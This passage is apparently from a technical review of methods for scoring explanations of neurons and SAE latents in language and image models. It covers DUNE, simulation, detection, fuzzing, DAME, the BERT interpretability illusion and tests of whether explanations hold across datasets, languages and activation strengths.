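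The full index has an AUROC of 0.987 for the same stage (one sentence in the paper gives 0.599, which conflicts with the paper's table). This measures how well the index separates real neurons from randomised data, but a researcher needs to separate polysemantic neurons from monosemantic ones. A neuron that responds only to dogs can have well-separated groups, such as close-ups and full-body shots. If the dataset labels breeds separately, the groups may even match the labels. The third measurement doesn't prevent this, because it checks that each group has a clear name but not that the names differ, so two groups that both clearly match "dog" would score well.

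The index is also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches instead of 50, the two rankings of the neurons correlated at only 0.42. When they replaced the text half of CLIP, the new scores for clear naming correlated with the originals at 0.21.

They then tested the groups by editing images. For ten neurons with high scores, they replaced the most active patch in an image with another patch. A patch from the same group raised the activation, while a patch from the neuron's other group lowered it significantly. They take this as evidence that the groups are real. However, a neuron that responds to both groups should respond well to a patch from either. The activation may have dropped because the new patch did not fit the rest of the image, and a control for that would help.

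Only the silhouette score carries over easily to language models, although Gupta and Kumar write that the index "extends naturally" to them. Excerpts from the web have no class labels. A researcher could label them by website or by the part of speech of the active token, but a unit's concepts may not follow either division. The list of phrases would have to cover spelling, grammar and code as well as things one can photograph. An explainer could write the phrases instead, but then vague explanations would be a problem again.

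### Grouping examples by what activated the unit

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) groups the examples by the neurons in the previous layer that made the unit activate, without embedding the examples. This is possible because a neuron's activation starts as a weighted sum in which each term is one upstream neuron's contribution. Suppose a neuron has three inputs, with weights 2, 1 and 3, and a constant of zero.

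| Active token | Upstream activations | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| puppy | 4, 1, 0 | 8, 1, 0 | 9 |
| kitten | 3, 2, 0 | 6, 2, 0 | 8 |
| kingside | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 9 | 10 |

The three sums are similar, so the neuron's activation does not distinguish pets from chess. The contributions do, since those for "puppy" and "kitten" have a cosine similarity of 0.98, while those for "puppy" and "kingside" have a similarity of 0.01. Each set of contributions also belongs to a single token, so the topic of a long excerpt matters only as far as it influenced that token.

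The method assumes that different concepts activate a neuron through different upstream neurons. This is plausible, but the resulting count could be too high or too low. The English and French words for "puppy" might activate the neuron through different upstream neurons although they express one concept, and two unrelated concepts might activate it through the same upstream neurons if those are polysemantic.

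Bağcı and colleagues form the groups with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for tightly packed points and leaves scattered ones out. If it finds only one group, they leave the neuron whole. Otherwise they replace the neuron with one subunit per group and divide its weights among the subunits so that the subunits' sums always add up to the neuron's original sum. The network's output stays the same, and researchers can test each subunit's top examples for coherence as they would any other unit's.

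They mainly studied DINOv2, an image network. To measure coherence, they took the 100 images that most activated each subunit and represented each image by the network's activations at the place where the subunit was most active. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs, giving more weight to strong activations. Unlike PRISM's score, this compares examples directly. A second test used correlation to measure how well a single concept predicted each subunit's activation on new images.

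| How they divided the neurons | Similarity of top examples | Prediction from one concept |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| At random | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| By contributions, with k-means | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| By contributions, with HDBSCAN | 0.65 | 0.34 |

Random division barely helps, so the improvement comes from the contributions and not just from having more units. HDBSCAN beats k-means on the first test but not on the second. The first test can also mislead. When Bağcı and colleagues clustered the network's activations directly, similarity rose to 0.80 but prediction fell to 0.26. The resulting units had an unfair advantage because the test measured similarity in the same space used to form them. Researchers should therefore avoid using the same embedding to form groups and to judge them.

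HDBSCAN does not need the number of groups in advance, but it does need a minimum group size. Both this minimum and the number of examples affect how many groups it finds. For the same layer of DINOv2, the average number of subunits per neuron changed as follows.

| Examples per neuron | Minimum group size | Subunits per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| 400,000 | 1,000 | 8.0 |
| 400,000 | 750 | 11.4 |

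Bağcı and colleagues adjusted these settings to match the sizes of the SAEs in their comparison, so the average of eight does not show how many concepts a neuron has. A researcher who reports a count should also report the settings, and preferably show that the count is stable when the settings change.

The method works on text without changes to the algorithm, and Bağcı and colleagues tried it on two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B. In one layer of Gemma, with 100,000 active tokens per neuron and a minimum group size of 250, the average neuron split into about 26 subunits. Explanations of the subunits predicted activity better than explanations of whole neurons, with scores of 76% and 62%. But splitting the neurons hardly made their examples more coherent as measured by intruder detection, where the subunits scored 20.8%, the whole neurons scored 20.3%, and guessing gives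 20%.

Weak activations may explain some of this. The subunits are active to some degree on most text, so a trial's activating excerpts may include many that barely activated the subunit. When Bağcı and colleagues required these excerpts to reach at least 75% of the subunit's maximum activation, the intruder score rose to 38.3%. But the same threshold also raised one SAE's score from 27.8% to 42.6%, so the increase alone is not evidence that splitting helped.

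The threshold for an activating example needs more care for text than it did for images. The minimum group size would also have to be much smaller with only PRISM's 1,000 excerpts. But the method should suit SAE latents, because a latent's activation also starts as a weighted sum.

The Gemma neurons also show how much a count depends on the chosen level of detail. Neuron 139 split into 24 subunits, and Bağcı and colleagues publish explanations of eight. One is about the Middle East, one about whiteness as a social concept and one about biology. Another is about script headers and file paths, one about HTML tags and one about font styles. If "computer code" is treated as a single concept, those last three count as one, and a count of 24 would be too high.

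Neuron 543 also split into 24 subunits, including ones for sports scores, copyright notices, wailing and mathematical notation. Before the split, its explanation was "mathematical limits and infinity", although the passages that activated it included ones about a chicken-and-waffles restaurant and the federal no-fly list. That explanation still scored 0.93 when Bağcı and colleagues tested how well it predicted the neuron's activity.

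## Testing whether the explanation predicts the unit's activity

The explanation "mathematical limits and infinity" scored 0.93, even though the neuron also activates on text about a restaurant and the no-fly list. The meaning of such a score depends on which texts the researchers used and what the judge had to predict about them. In most of these tests, the judge sees the explanation but not the unit's activations, and the researchers compare its predictions with the actual activations. Each version of the test fails to detect some kinds of bad explanation.

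### Predicting the activation on every token

In simulation, the method that Bills and colleagues introduced, the judge predicts a number for every token. The researchers set negative activations to zero and convert the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the guesses *s* and the true values *a*:

*r* = Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*a*ᵢ − *ā*) / √(Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² · Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)²)

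Here *i* runs over the tokens, and *s̄* and *ā* are the averages of *s* and *a*. Suppose the invented pet neuron has the value 8 on "hamster" in "who feeds your hamster when you travel" and 0 on the other six words. A judge who guesses 10 for "hamster" and 0 elsewhere scores 1, because correlation ignores overall scale. If the judge also guesses 5 for "feeds", the score falls to 0.88.

Converting activations to a scale of 0 to 10 can lose information. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that one extreme value distorts the whole scale. If a latent reaches 100 once and otherwise stays between 1 and 4, all its ordinary activations round to zero, and a judge gets no credit for predicting them correctly.

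Because the judge has to guess a value for every token, simulation is expensive, and researchers usually run it on few texts. OpenAI's scores used five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* shows what this can miss. Suppose that a neuron activates only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but this will usually affect the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If a share *p* of the corpus's excerpts contain it, the probability is

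1 − (1 − *p*)⁵.

When one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", this is about 0.5%, so the explanation will nearly always receive a perfect score.

OpenAI checked simulation against a more demanding test, which Zhang and Wang describe. The researchers replaced the neuron's true activations in GPT-2 XL with the simulated ones, measured how much the model's output changed, and compared this with the change from using the neuron's average activation instead. The score is 1 if the simulated values leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the average. OpenAI found that the correlation score was a reasonable substitute for this test. But the test has the same weakness if the texts rarely contain "2001".

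### An audit of 300 high-scoring explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also measured how much the scores had failed to capture. The researchers randomly sampled 300 explanations from about 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8 for GPT-2 XL neurons. They tested separately whether each neuron activated on everything its explanation described and whether it activated on nothing else.

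To find false positives, where the explanation wrongly predicts activity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each in a sentence, then ran GPT-2 XL on these sentences to see whether the neuron activated. To find misses, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fitted the explanation. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the rest along with ambiguous cases.

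This gives two measures. Precision is the share of fitting words and phrases on which the neuron activates, and recall is the share of activating text that fits the explanation. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The average F1 was 0.56. When the researchers paired neurons with other neurons' explanations at random, it was 0.

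One neuron's explanation was "days of the week", but the neuron activated on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday". It also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron was supposed to respond to four-digit years, but it activated on "1959" and not on "2003".

Among these 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of about −0.1 with OpenAI's score, so explanations that scored 0.95 did not tend to have a higher F1 than those that scored 0.8. This does not show that simulation scores are useless in general, because all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak over such a narrow range.

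The low recall may come partly from how the researchers defined activity. They counted any value above zero as active, and GPT-2's neurons are rarely exactly zero. An explanation based on a neuron's five strongest excerpts could describe its strong activations correctly and still miss many faint ones. This definition is less likely to explain the low precision, because a neuron at or below zero on "Thursday" does not respond to it even faintly.

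The researchers also fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations with a cut-off, to each explanation. With one neuron, the probe raised the average F1 only to 0.60. With the 16 neurons whose explanations were most similar to the one under test, F1 reached 0.73, but with 16 random neurons it reached 0.69. So although a group of neurons predicted the concept better than a single neuron, using the explanations to choose the group helped little.

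An explanation that predicts when a neuron activates may not describe what the neuron does. To test the latter, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. They ran this test on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, replacing groups of 1% to 100% of the available neurons.

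Groups of neurons with the right explanations usually had no more effect than random groups. Using explanations about numbers to choose neurons worked better than chance, but far worse than choosing neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant tokens. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron had the expected effect. This result is weak evidence against any one explanation, since a model may spread a concept over hundreds of neurons, each of which tracks it correctly. But someone who wants to edit a model could not rely on these explanations to find the right neurons.

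Paulo and colleagues later devised a score for explanations of a latent's effects. They generate text with and without artificially changing the latent, then measure how much more probability a language model assigns to the explanation after reading the changed text than after reading the unchanged text. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. A low predictive score may therefore mean that a latent is easier to describe by its effect on the generated text than by what activates it.

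### Picking out texts and tokens

To test explanations of what activates a latent, Paulo and colleagues replaced simulation with simpler tasks. They reason that a latent is zero on nearly all text, so an explanation is useful mainly for telling when the latent is active at all.

In detection, the judge reads the explanation and five whole excerpts, and marks each excerpt 1 if it should activate the latent and 0 if not. One way to summarise the answers is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating excerpts that the judge marks 1 and the share of non-activating excerpts that it marks 0. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, regardless of how many excerpts of each kind there are.

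A detection test doesn't require the judge to identify which token activates the latent, so the explanation "football" may score very well for a latent that responds to "the" in football reports. The test also can't show whether a latent responds to a word everywhere or only in a certain context, unless the non-activating excerpts include near misses as well as random ones.

In fuzzing, the judge sees highlighted tokens and decides whether all the highlights are correct. For the pet neuron, "our old <<terrier>> hates the postman" is correct and "our old terrier hates the <<postman>>" is not. This tests where the neuron is active, but an explanation can score well even if it describes only the tokens and leaves out the context.

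One latent in Gemma 2 9B activates on "is" in phrases such as "This is needed because". Its explanation, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 in fuzzing and 0.43 in detection. Fuzzing highlights "is", so the judge could easily match the explanation to the word. Detection has no highlights, and because most English passages contain a verb of this kind, the explanation gave the judge little basis for identifying the passages that activate the latent.

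Fuzzing can also be too easy. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 in fuzzing but only 0.19 in simulation. The judge could do well in fuzzing by accepting highlighted addresses and rejecting other highlighted text, but in simulation it had to identify which part of the address activated the latent, and the explanation did not include that information.

Embedding retrieval needs no judge that can follow instructions. Paulo and colleagues embed the explanation as a search query, embed the excerpts, and rank them by their cosine similarity to the query. The score is the AUROC of this ranking. The embedding test of Paulo and Belrose instead compares excerpts with one another and uses no explanation.

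Retrieval mostly measures whether a passage and an explanation share a subject. For a latent that activates on "plus", an explanation about conjunctions and logical operators scored 0.73 in simulation but only 0.43 in retrieval, because sentences containing "plus" can be about anything. Another explanation, about words for movement and progression, scored 0.74 in retrieval but 0.04 in simulation. The activating passages tended to mention movement, but the simulator predicted activation on the wrong words.

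Paulo and colleagues also tried surprisal scoring, which measures how much better a language model predicts the words of an excerpt when given the explanation instead of the dummy text "Various unrelated sentences". The improvement should be greater for excerpts that activate the unit. They again reported an AUROC. Surprisal scores agreed least with those of the other tests.

The table gives the cost of each main test with 100 excerpts per latent. The last column gives the rank correlation between each test's scores and human ratings of 81 explanations.

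| Test | Tokens read per latent | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 105,000 | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding retrieval | 4,000 | $50 | 0.32 |

The first three rows assume that Llama 3.1 70B is the judge. Fuzzing is the best single test on these figures because it is much cheaper than simulation and closer to the human ratings. But Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test, since the scores often disagree. Across 800 explanations, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing, 0.44 with detection and 0.28 with embedding retrieval. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the explanation identifies the right tokens but leaves out their context.

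All these tests also depend on how the judge reads the explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* quotes the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", from which a judge could reasonably predict either activity or no activity on a question mark. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", which is no clearer, because "pizza and related food items" might include lasagne, or only mozzarella.

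### Writing new texts from the explanation

The audit found false positives by generating text to fit each explanation. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) turns the same idea into a general test for image networks. It gives the explanation to an image generator, runs the network on the resulting pictures, and compares the neuron's activations with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. PRISM uses the same two scores for language models, with generated texts in place of pictures.

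Let *A*₀ be the activations on the control set and *A*₁ those on the generated set. The first score is an AUROC, the share of all pairs in which the generated item activates the neuron more strongly:

AUROC = (number of pairs with *a* < *b*) / (|*A*₀| × |*A*₁|), for *a* in *A*₀ and *b* in *A*₁.

The second is the mean activation difference, in units of the control set's standard deviation:

MAD = (mean of *A*₁ − mean of *A*₀) / standard deviation of *A*₀.

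If the control activations are 0, 0, 1 and 3 and the generated ones are 2 and 4, the generated activation is higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. The generated mean is 3, the control mean is 1, and the standard deviation of the control activations is 1.41, so the MAD is 2/1.41, or about 1.41. The AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, while the MAD measures how far apart the means are.

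CoSy tests its method on output neurons, whose correct labels are known, from four image classifiers. The average AUROC was 0.98 or 0.99 for correct labels and 0.44 to 0.49 for random ones. The average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for correct labels and close to zero for random ones.

Both formulas can fail on SAE latents, which are exactly zero on most text. If neither the control text nor the generated text activates the latent, the pair is a tie, which counts as 0 in the AUROC formula. A useless explanation could then score near 0 instead of 0.5. Counting each tie as half fixes this. If no control text activates the latent, the standard deviation of the control activations is zero, and the MAD is undefined because it divides by that value.

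A more basic limitation is that generated texts reveal only false positives. For the earlier unit with excerpts about baking, tennis and renting, the explanation "baking" could score perfectly, since every generated text about baking might activate the unit. The test would miss that the unit also activates on text about tennis and renting. The audit avoided this problem by also collecting real text that activated the neuron.

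The score also depends on the generator. In the CoSy comparison, MILAN often produced explanations such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", and most of its scores were close to chance. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that image generators have trouble with abstract concepts, so some of these explanations may be better than their scores suggest. They add that a good explanation should be understandable anyway, which is a fair objection to "similar patterns" but less so to "white areas". Language models have similar trouble with spelling. The audit used a program to check explanations about word forms because GPT-3.5 made mistakes.

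### Ranking excerpts by strength

Detection treats a barely active excerpt the same as a very active one. Zhang and Wang designed DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation) to account for activation strength without simulation's distorted scale. The judge reads the explanation and three excerpts, then ranks the excerpts by how strongly they should activate the latent. There are six possible orders, so guessing succeeds one time in six.

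Zhang and Wang first sort the excerpts by activation. The top 20 go to the explainer. The next 20 form the high group, the 20 after those form the middle group, and the 20 weakest form the low group, some of which may not activate the latent at all. Each question uses one excerpt from each group, with the most active token in each excerpt highlighted. A latent's score is the share of 20 questions on which the judge orders all three excerpts correctly. The name comes from the way Zhang and Wang choose latents, sampling each one according to its share of the total activation.

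One comparison of scoring methods used 80 synthetic units with known rules. Each rule specified one kind of text that activates the unit strongly, one that activates it moderately and one that does not activate it. Each unit had two explanations, a correct one and one that swapped "strongly" and "moderately". A good scoring method should give the correct explanation a higher score.

DAME gave the correct explanation a higher score for all 80 units. Predicting strength on a fixed scale, as in simulation, did so for 67 units, and detection and fuzzing-style methods did so for at most 22. This confirms that ranking is sensitive to strength, but the test was unlikely to favour detection because both explanations describe the same texts as active. A judge who only has to say whether a text is active should score them equally.

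The fuzzing-style method did worse than that. Zhang and Wang's results with ties counted as half imply that it preferred the reversed explanation for at least 41 of the 80 units. Ignoring strength would only have produced ties, so something about the prompt or the judge must have caused this preference. The result may therefore not apply to Paulo and colleagues' original version of fuzzing.

Zhang and Wang also object that detection cannot test rare latents, because a random sample of text may contain no activating examples. Paulo and colleagues avoid this problem by always including 100 activating excerpts. Rare latents are a bigger problem for DAME, which requires 80 activating excerpts but, with the typical settings in the paper's appendix, searches only 1,600 excerpts of 16 tokens each. A latent that activates on one token in a thousand would activate in at most about 26 of those excerpts,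 so DAME would leave it out.

### Why a list of unrelated concepts can win

Suppose a unit responds to three unrelated concepts. Chess accounts for 60% of its activating texts, soup for 30%, and Portuguese surnames for 10%. Suppose also that a detection test has equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, and that the judge applies every explanation correctly.

- The explanation "A" fits 60% of the activating texts and none of the others. Its balanced accuracy is (0.60 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.80.
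- A vague explanation, such as "specialised terms", fits all the activating texts but also 40% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is (1.00 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.80.
- "A or B or C" fits all the activating texts and none of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 1.00.

"A" and the vague explanation get the same score because the test uses equal numbers of texts that activate the unit and texts that don't, but they would be very different to use. If the unit activates on one text in a thousand, a collection of 100,000 texts contains 100 that activate it. "A" picks out 60 of these and no other texts. The vague explanation picks out all 100 along with 39,960 others, so only about one in 400 of the texts it picks out activates the unit.

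The other tests can be worked out in the same way with some simplifications. In the table, each text in the simulation test is either active or inactive, and ties in the test with generated texts count as half. The ranking results assume that strength does not depend on the concept, that the weakest text is inactive, and that the judge puts matching texts first and otherwise guesses.

| Test | "A" | Vague explanation | "A or B or C" |
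|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Simulation, correlation | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Generated texts, AUROC | 1.00 | About 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Ranking three texts, share correct | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The list comes first or joint first every time. This ranking is correct, because the list describes what the unit does most accurately, but its perfect score is not evidence that the unit responds to one concept. For a real latent, Paulo and colleagues' explanation about buffers, zones, cushions or "Buffy" beat the narrower one about buffers in detection and also in fuzzing, by 0.95 to 0.80.

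Zhang and Wang put the general argument as follows. A predictive score measures how much better a judge does with the explanation than with an uninformative one:

lift = average score with the explanation − average score with an uninformative prediction.

This formula does not include the number of concepts in the explanation, so a unit that responds to five unrelated concepts can have the same lift as a unit that responds to one, provided that the explanation covers all five. Zhang and Wang conclude that a high score does not prove that a unit is monosemantic. A monosemantic unit can also score low if the explainer misses its concept.

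The argument is sound and also applies to DAME, as Zhang and Wang accept. They still describe latents with lower DAME scores as less monosemantic. The scores alone cannot establish this, but Zhang and Wang also offer evidence from synthetic data.

Predictive scores can still help show that a unit responds to a single concept. If an explanation fits nearly all of a unit's activating texts and almost no others, its *c* is near 1 and its *b* is near 0, as coherence requires. The explanation must also name one concept. "Household pets" clearly does, so a high score for it is strong evidence of coherence, whereas the same score for "A or B or C" is evidence of a mixture.

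### Limiting the explanation or scoring its parts

One way to discourage explanations that list unrelated concepts is to limit their length. Zhang and Wang tell their explainer to use at most 15 words, partly for this reason. But the list "chess openings, soup recipes or Portuguese surnames" has only seven words. A limit short enough to exclude it would also exclude many good explanations of single concepts, such as "the word 'stop' right after a negation", which also has seven.

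The word limit also had less effect than one might expect. When Zhang and Wang asked for at most 15 words, the explanations averaged 23. When they repeated the experiment on 2,240 latents with limits of 30 and 60 words, the averages rose to 29 and 35, but the share of correct rankings rose only from 57% to 59% and 60%. The gain would probably have been larger if the 15-word limit had been cutting off many useful lists, although the 7-billion-parameter model used as both explainer and judge may have made poor use of the extra words.

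Paulo and colleagues plan to take length into account in future scores. The difficulty is deciding how much to penalize each word. In the example, "chess" scores 0.80 with one word, and "chess, soup or Portuguese surnames" scores 1.00 with five. With a penalty of more than 0.05 per word, "chess" scores higher. The same penalty lowers the score of "the word 'stop' right after a negation" by more than 0.35, even though that explanation names a single concept.

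Splitting the explanation at each "or" and scoring the parts separately is more informative. In the example, A alone has a balanced accuracy of 0.80, B 0.65 and C 0.55, while the whole list has 1.00. The gap between the best part and the whole list shows that some of the list's accuracy comes from combining the parts.

Scoring the parts can also reveal a false item. Suppose the explainer adds a fourth concept, D, that never activates the unit. If one text in a thousand mentions D, a test with 100 non-activating texts will probably include no mention of it, and "A or B or C or D" will still score 1.00. But if the researcher generates ten texts about D alone, the unit will stay inactive on all of them. The same check would have revealed that "2001" was a false item in the explanation about years.

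The parts' scores do not show whether the parts are related. A unit that responds to dogs in 60% of cases, cats in 30% and hamsters in 10% gets the same scores as one that responds to chess, soup and surnames in those proportions. To distinguish the two units, the researcher can ask for one phrase that covers all the parts and score it too. "Household pets" should score about as well as "dogs, cats or hamsters". For chess, soup and surnames, the best single phrase may be "specialised terms", which scores 0.80, compared with 1.00 for the list.

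The drop in predictive accuracy from the best list to the best single phrase estimates how much the unit's activity depends on several concepts. The estimate works only if the explainer finds the best phrase and the test includes non-activating texts that a vague phrase would wrongly match. A person or a judge also has to confirm that the phrase names one concept. Otherwise, an explainer could offer "chess-and-soup vocabulary" and remove most of the drop.

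## Repeating the test at other activation strengths and on other text

A set of examples can share one obvious concept and still misrepresent the unit, because the examples usually come from a single corpus and from the unit's strongest activations. An explanation written from them may still predict further examples of the same kind very well. To find out whether the concept holds more widely, researchers have to repeat their tests on other kinds of text and at other activation strengths.

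### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The clearest warning comes from a study of BERT, a 2018 Google language model. BERT adds a marker to the start of each sentence, and the 768 numbers its final layer computes for this marker serve as a summary of the sentence. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number as a neuron and looked in each of four datasets for the sentences on which it was highest. The table shows the results for neuron 221.

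| Dataset | Sentences | Published top examples for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Sentences that begin with a date |
| Random Wikipedia text | 203,736 | None given |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes something out of a pocket or briefcase |

Anyone who saw only the Quora questions would conclude that the neuron responds to questions about songs, and nothing in those examples suggests otherwise.

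To find out how common this is, two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any property that several sentences shared, such as a subject, a phrase or a similar length. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or random sentences. Some of the top examples came from random directions, which are random weighted sums of all 768 numbers.

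| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Patterns were easy to find within one dataset, but they often changed from one dataset to the next. Bolukbasi and colleagues do not report how often a pattern reappeared, but they counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the datasets, after merging patterns with the same meaning. The 25 sets include at most eight from any one dataset, which suggests that they cover about eight neurons, each with sets from about three datasets. If so, the annotators found a different pattern for a neuron in nearly every dataset where they found one at all.

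For every neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues also divided each dataset into five equal parts by the neuron's activation and checked whether each of 915 words became steadily more or less common from one part to the next. In a single dataset, about 27% of word-neuron pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. About 8% showed the same trend in two datasets, and only 1.6% showed it in all four. Chance would produce far fewer trends shared by all four datasets, so some neurons do respond to something general, but only about one in seventeen of the trends found in a single dataset held in all of them.

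### Why the patterns changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by the geometry of BERT's sentence summaries. Each summary is a point in a space with 768 dimensions, and a neuron is one axis of that space. The four datasets occupy different regions, and a linear classifier can identify which dataset a sentence came from with high accuracy. Within each region, sentences with similar content lie close together. The sentences farthest along an axis in one dataset are therefore often close to each other, so they have something in common even if the axis doesn't represent it.

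Latitude works in a similar way. People in Italy's northernmost villages mostly speak German, while those in Finland's speak Sámi. Someone who studied only Italy might mistake a local pattern for a general one and decide that latitude measures how German a village is. The fall in temperature towards the north, which generally holds in both countries, is more like the 1.6% of trends that held in every dataset.

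To test this account, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances between a neuron's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets of distances was 0.026 when annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 when they had not. The difference is statistically clear, but both overlaps are very small, so closeness in the space may be only part of the explanation. The number of patterns found also depended on the annotator, with one finding 0.56 per set and another 1.6.

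*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* is often cited as a case of polysemantic neurons. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), for example, attributes the conflicting results to "subtle polysemanticity". This would mean that neuron 221 responds to song questions, dates and people reaching into their pockets, whereas on the geometric reading it need not represent any of them. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, which fits the geometric reading but doesn't rule out polysemanticity, because a random direction would also mix many concepts. On either reading, an explanation based on one dataset fails on the others.

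### Later tests on other models

The full experiment does not seem to have been repeated on the latents of a current model. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recommends confirming explanations on several datasets. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tried to avoid the problem by taking top examples from The Pile, which combines books, code, academic writing and other sources. They studied neurons that help GPT-2 and a similar model predict one particular word. None of the 50 sets of top examples came from a single source, and 46 came from at least three. A pattern shared by texts from several sources is better evidence for an explanation than one found only on Quora.

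But the top examples from a mixed corpus can all come from one dataset. In BERT, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped for only 38% of the pairs of datasets that Bolukbasi and colleagues compared. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one dataset had a higher activation than every top sentence from the other, so if the two had been pooled, the top ten would all have come from one of them.

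The closest recent test on latents is *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), which kept the content of the text fixed and changed its language and script. Karne used 300 sentences and SAEs for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. He chose latents that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation, and whose Neuronpedia explanations described content, not spelling or language. He then measured how often these latents were inactive on other versions of the same sentence. Serbian is especially useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word.

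| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

One latent with the explanation "Olympic athletes" was active on every version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic, an exception that the explanation does not indicate.

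The English and Russian rates are low partly because Karne selected the latents on English and Russian text. He looked only at the last token of each sentence, so a latent he counted as inactive may have been active earlier in the sentence. The results barely changed when he included latents whose explanations were not about content, which suggests that the test measures the latents' consistency more than the quality of the explanations. The test also can't reveal a second meaning, such as dates for neuron 221, because every version of a sentence has the same content. Karne suggests drawing top examples from several languages, but he has not tested whether this produces better explanations.

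### Coherence at lower activation strengths

The same problem can arise within one corpus if a unit responds to different things at different strengths. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, human accuracy was 78% in the highest deciles and 65% overall, so weaker examples were less coherent on average. Accuracy for the most coherent latents stayed above 75% even in their lowest deciles, but it fell more sharply for the others.

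A latent can score high in every decile even if its concept changes from one decile to another, as the invented unit for pets and kitchen furniture illustrated. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran a version in which all five excerpts activated the latent, but one came from a different decile. With four excerpts from the highest decile and one from the lowest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. With one strongly activating excerpt among four weakly activating ones, its accuracy fell to about 13%, below the 20% expected from guessing.

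The table shows what the ideal judge from the earlier calculations would score on different kinds of unit if it guessed whenever all or none of the excerpts matched.

| What the weak excerpts contain | Finds a weak one among strong | Finds a strong one among weak |
|---|---|---|
| The same concept, equally clear | 20% | 20% |
| The same concept, visibly milder | 100% | 100% |
| One different concept | 100% | 100% |
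| Nothing in common | 100% | 20% |
| The same concept in 60%, unrelated text in 40% | 52% | 3% |
| *Llama's actual average* | *51%* | *about 13%* |

If a unit responds to one concept that is either present or absent, the judge would score at chance in both columns. If the concept comes in degrees, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart, but equally so in both directions. A unit that responds to a separate concept at low strength would also give equal scores. Llama's scores are very unequal, so none of these kinds of unit can be typical of these latents.

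The mixture of the main concept and unrelated text fits Llama's 13% score best, and is the only case in the table that produces a score below chance. Suppose the strong excerpt is about a puppy, and the weak ones are about a kitten, a hamster, a tax form and a bridge. The puppy matches two of the others, so the judge chooses the tax form or the bridge. Llama would make more mistakes than an ideal judge, which could explain why it scored 13% rather than 3%.

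Paulo and Belrose draw a stronger conclusion, that most latents cannot be both binary and monosemantic. This is likely, but the average score can't quite establish it, because the judge would also score 51% if it were always right on 39% of the latents and guessed on the other 61%. It is unrealistic to expect the judge to always be right, however. If it could achieve at most 78%, like the humans in the highest deciles, slightly more than half of the latents would have to change with strength. Separate results for each latent would show whether that many do.

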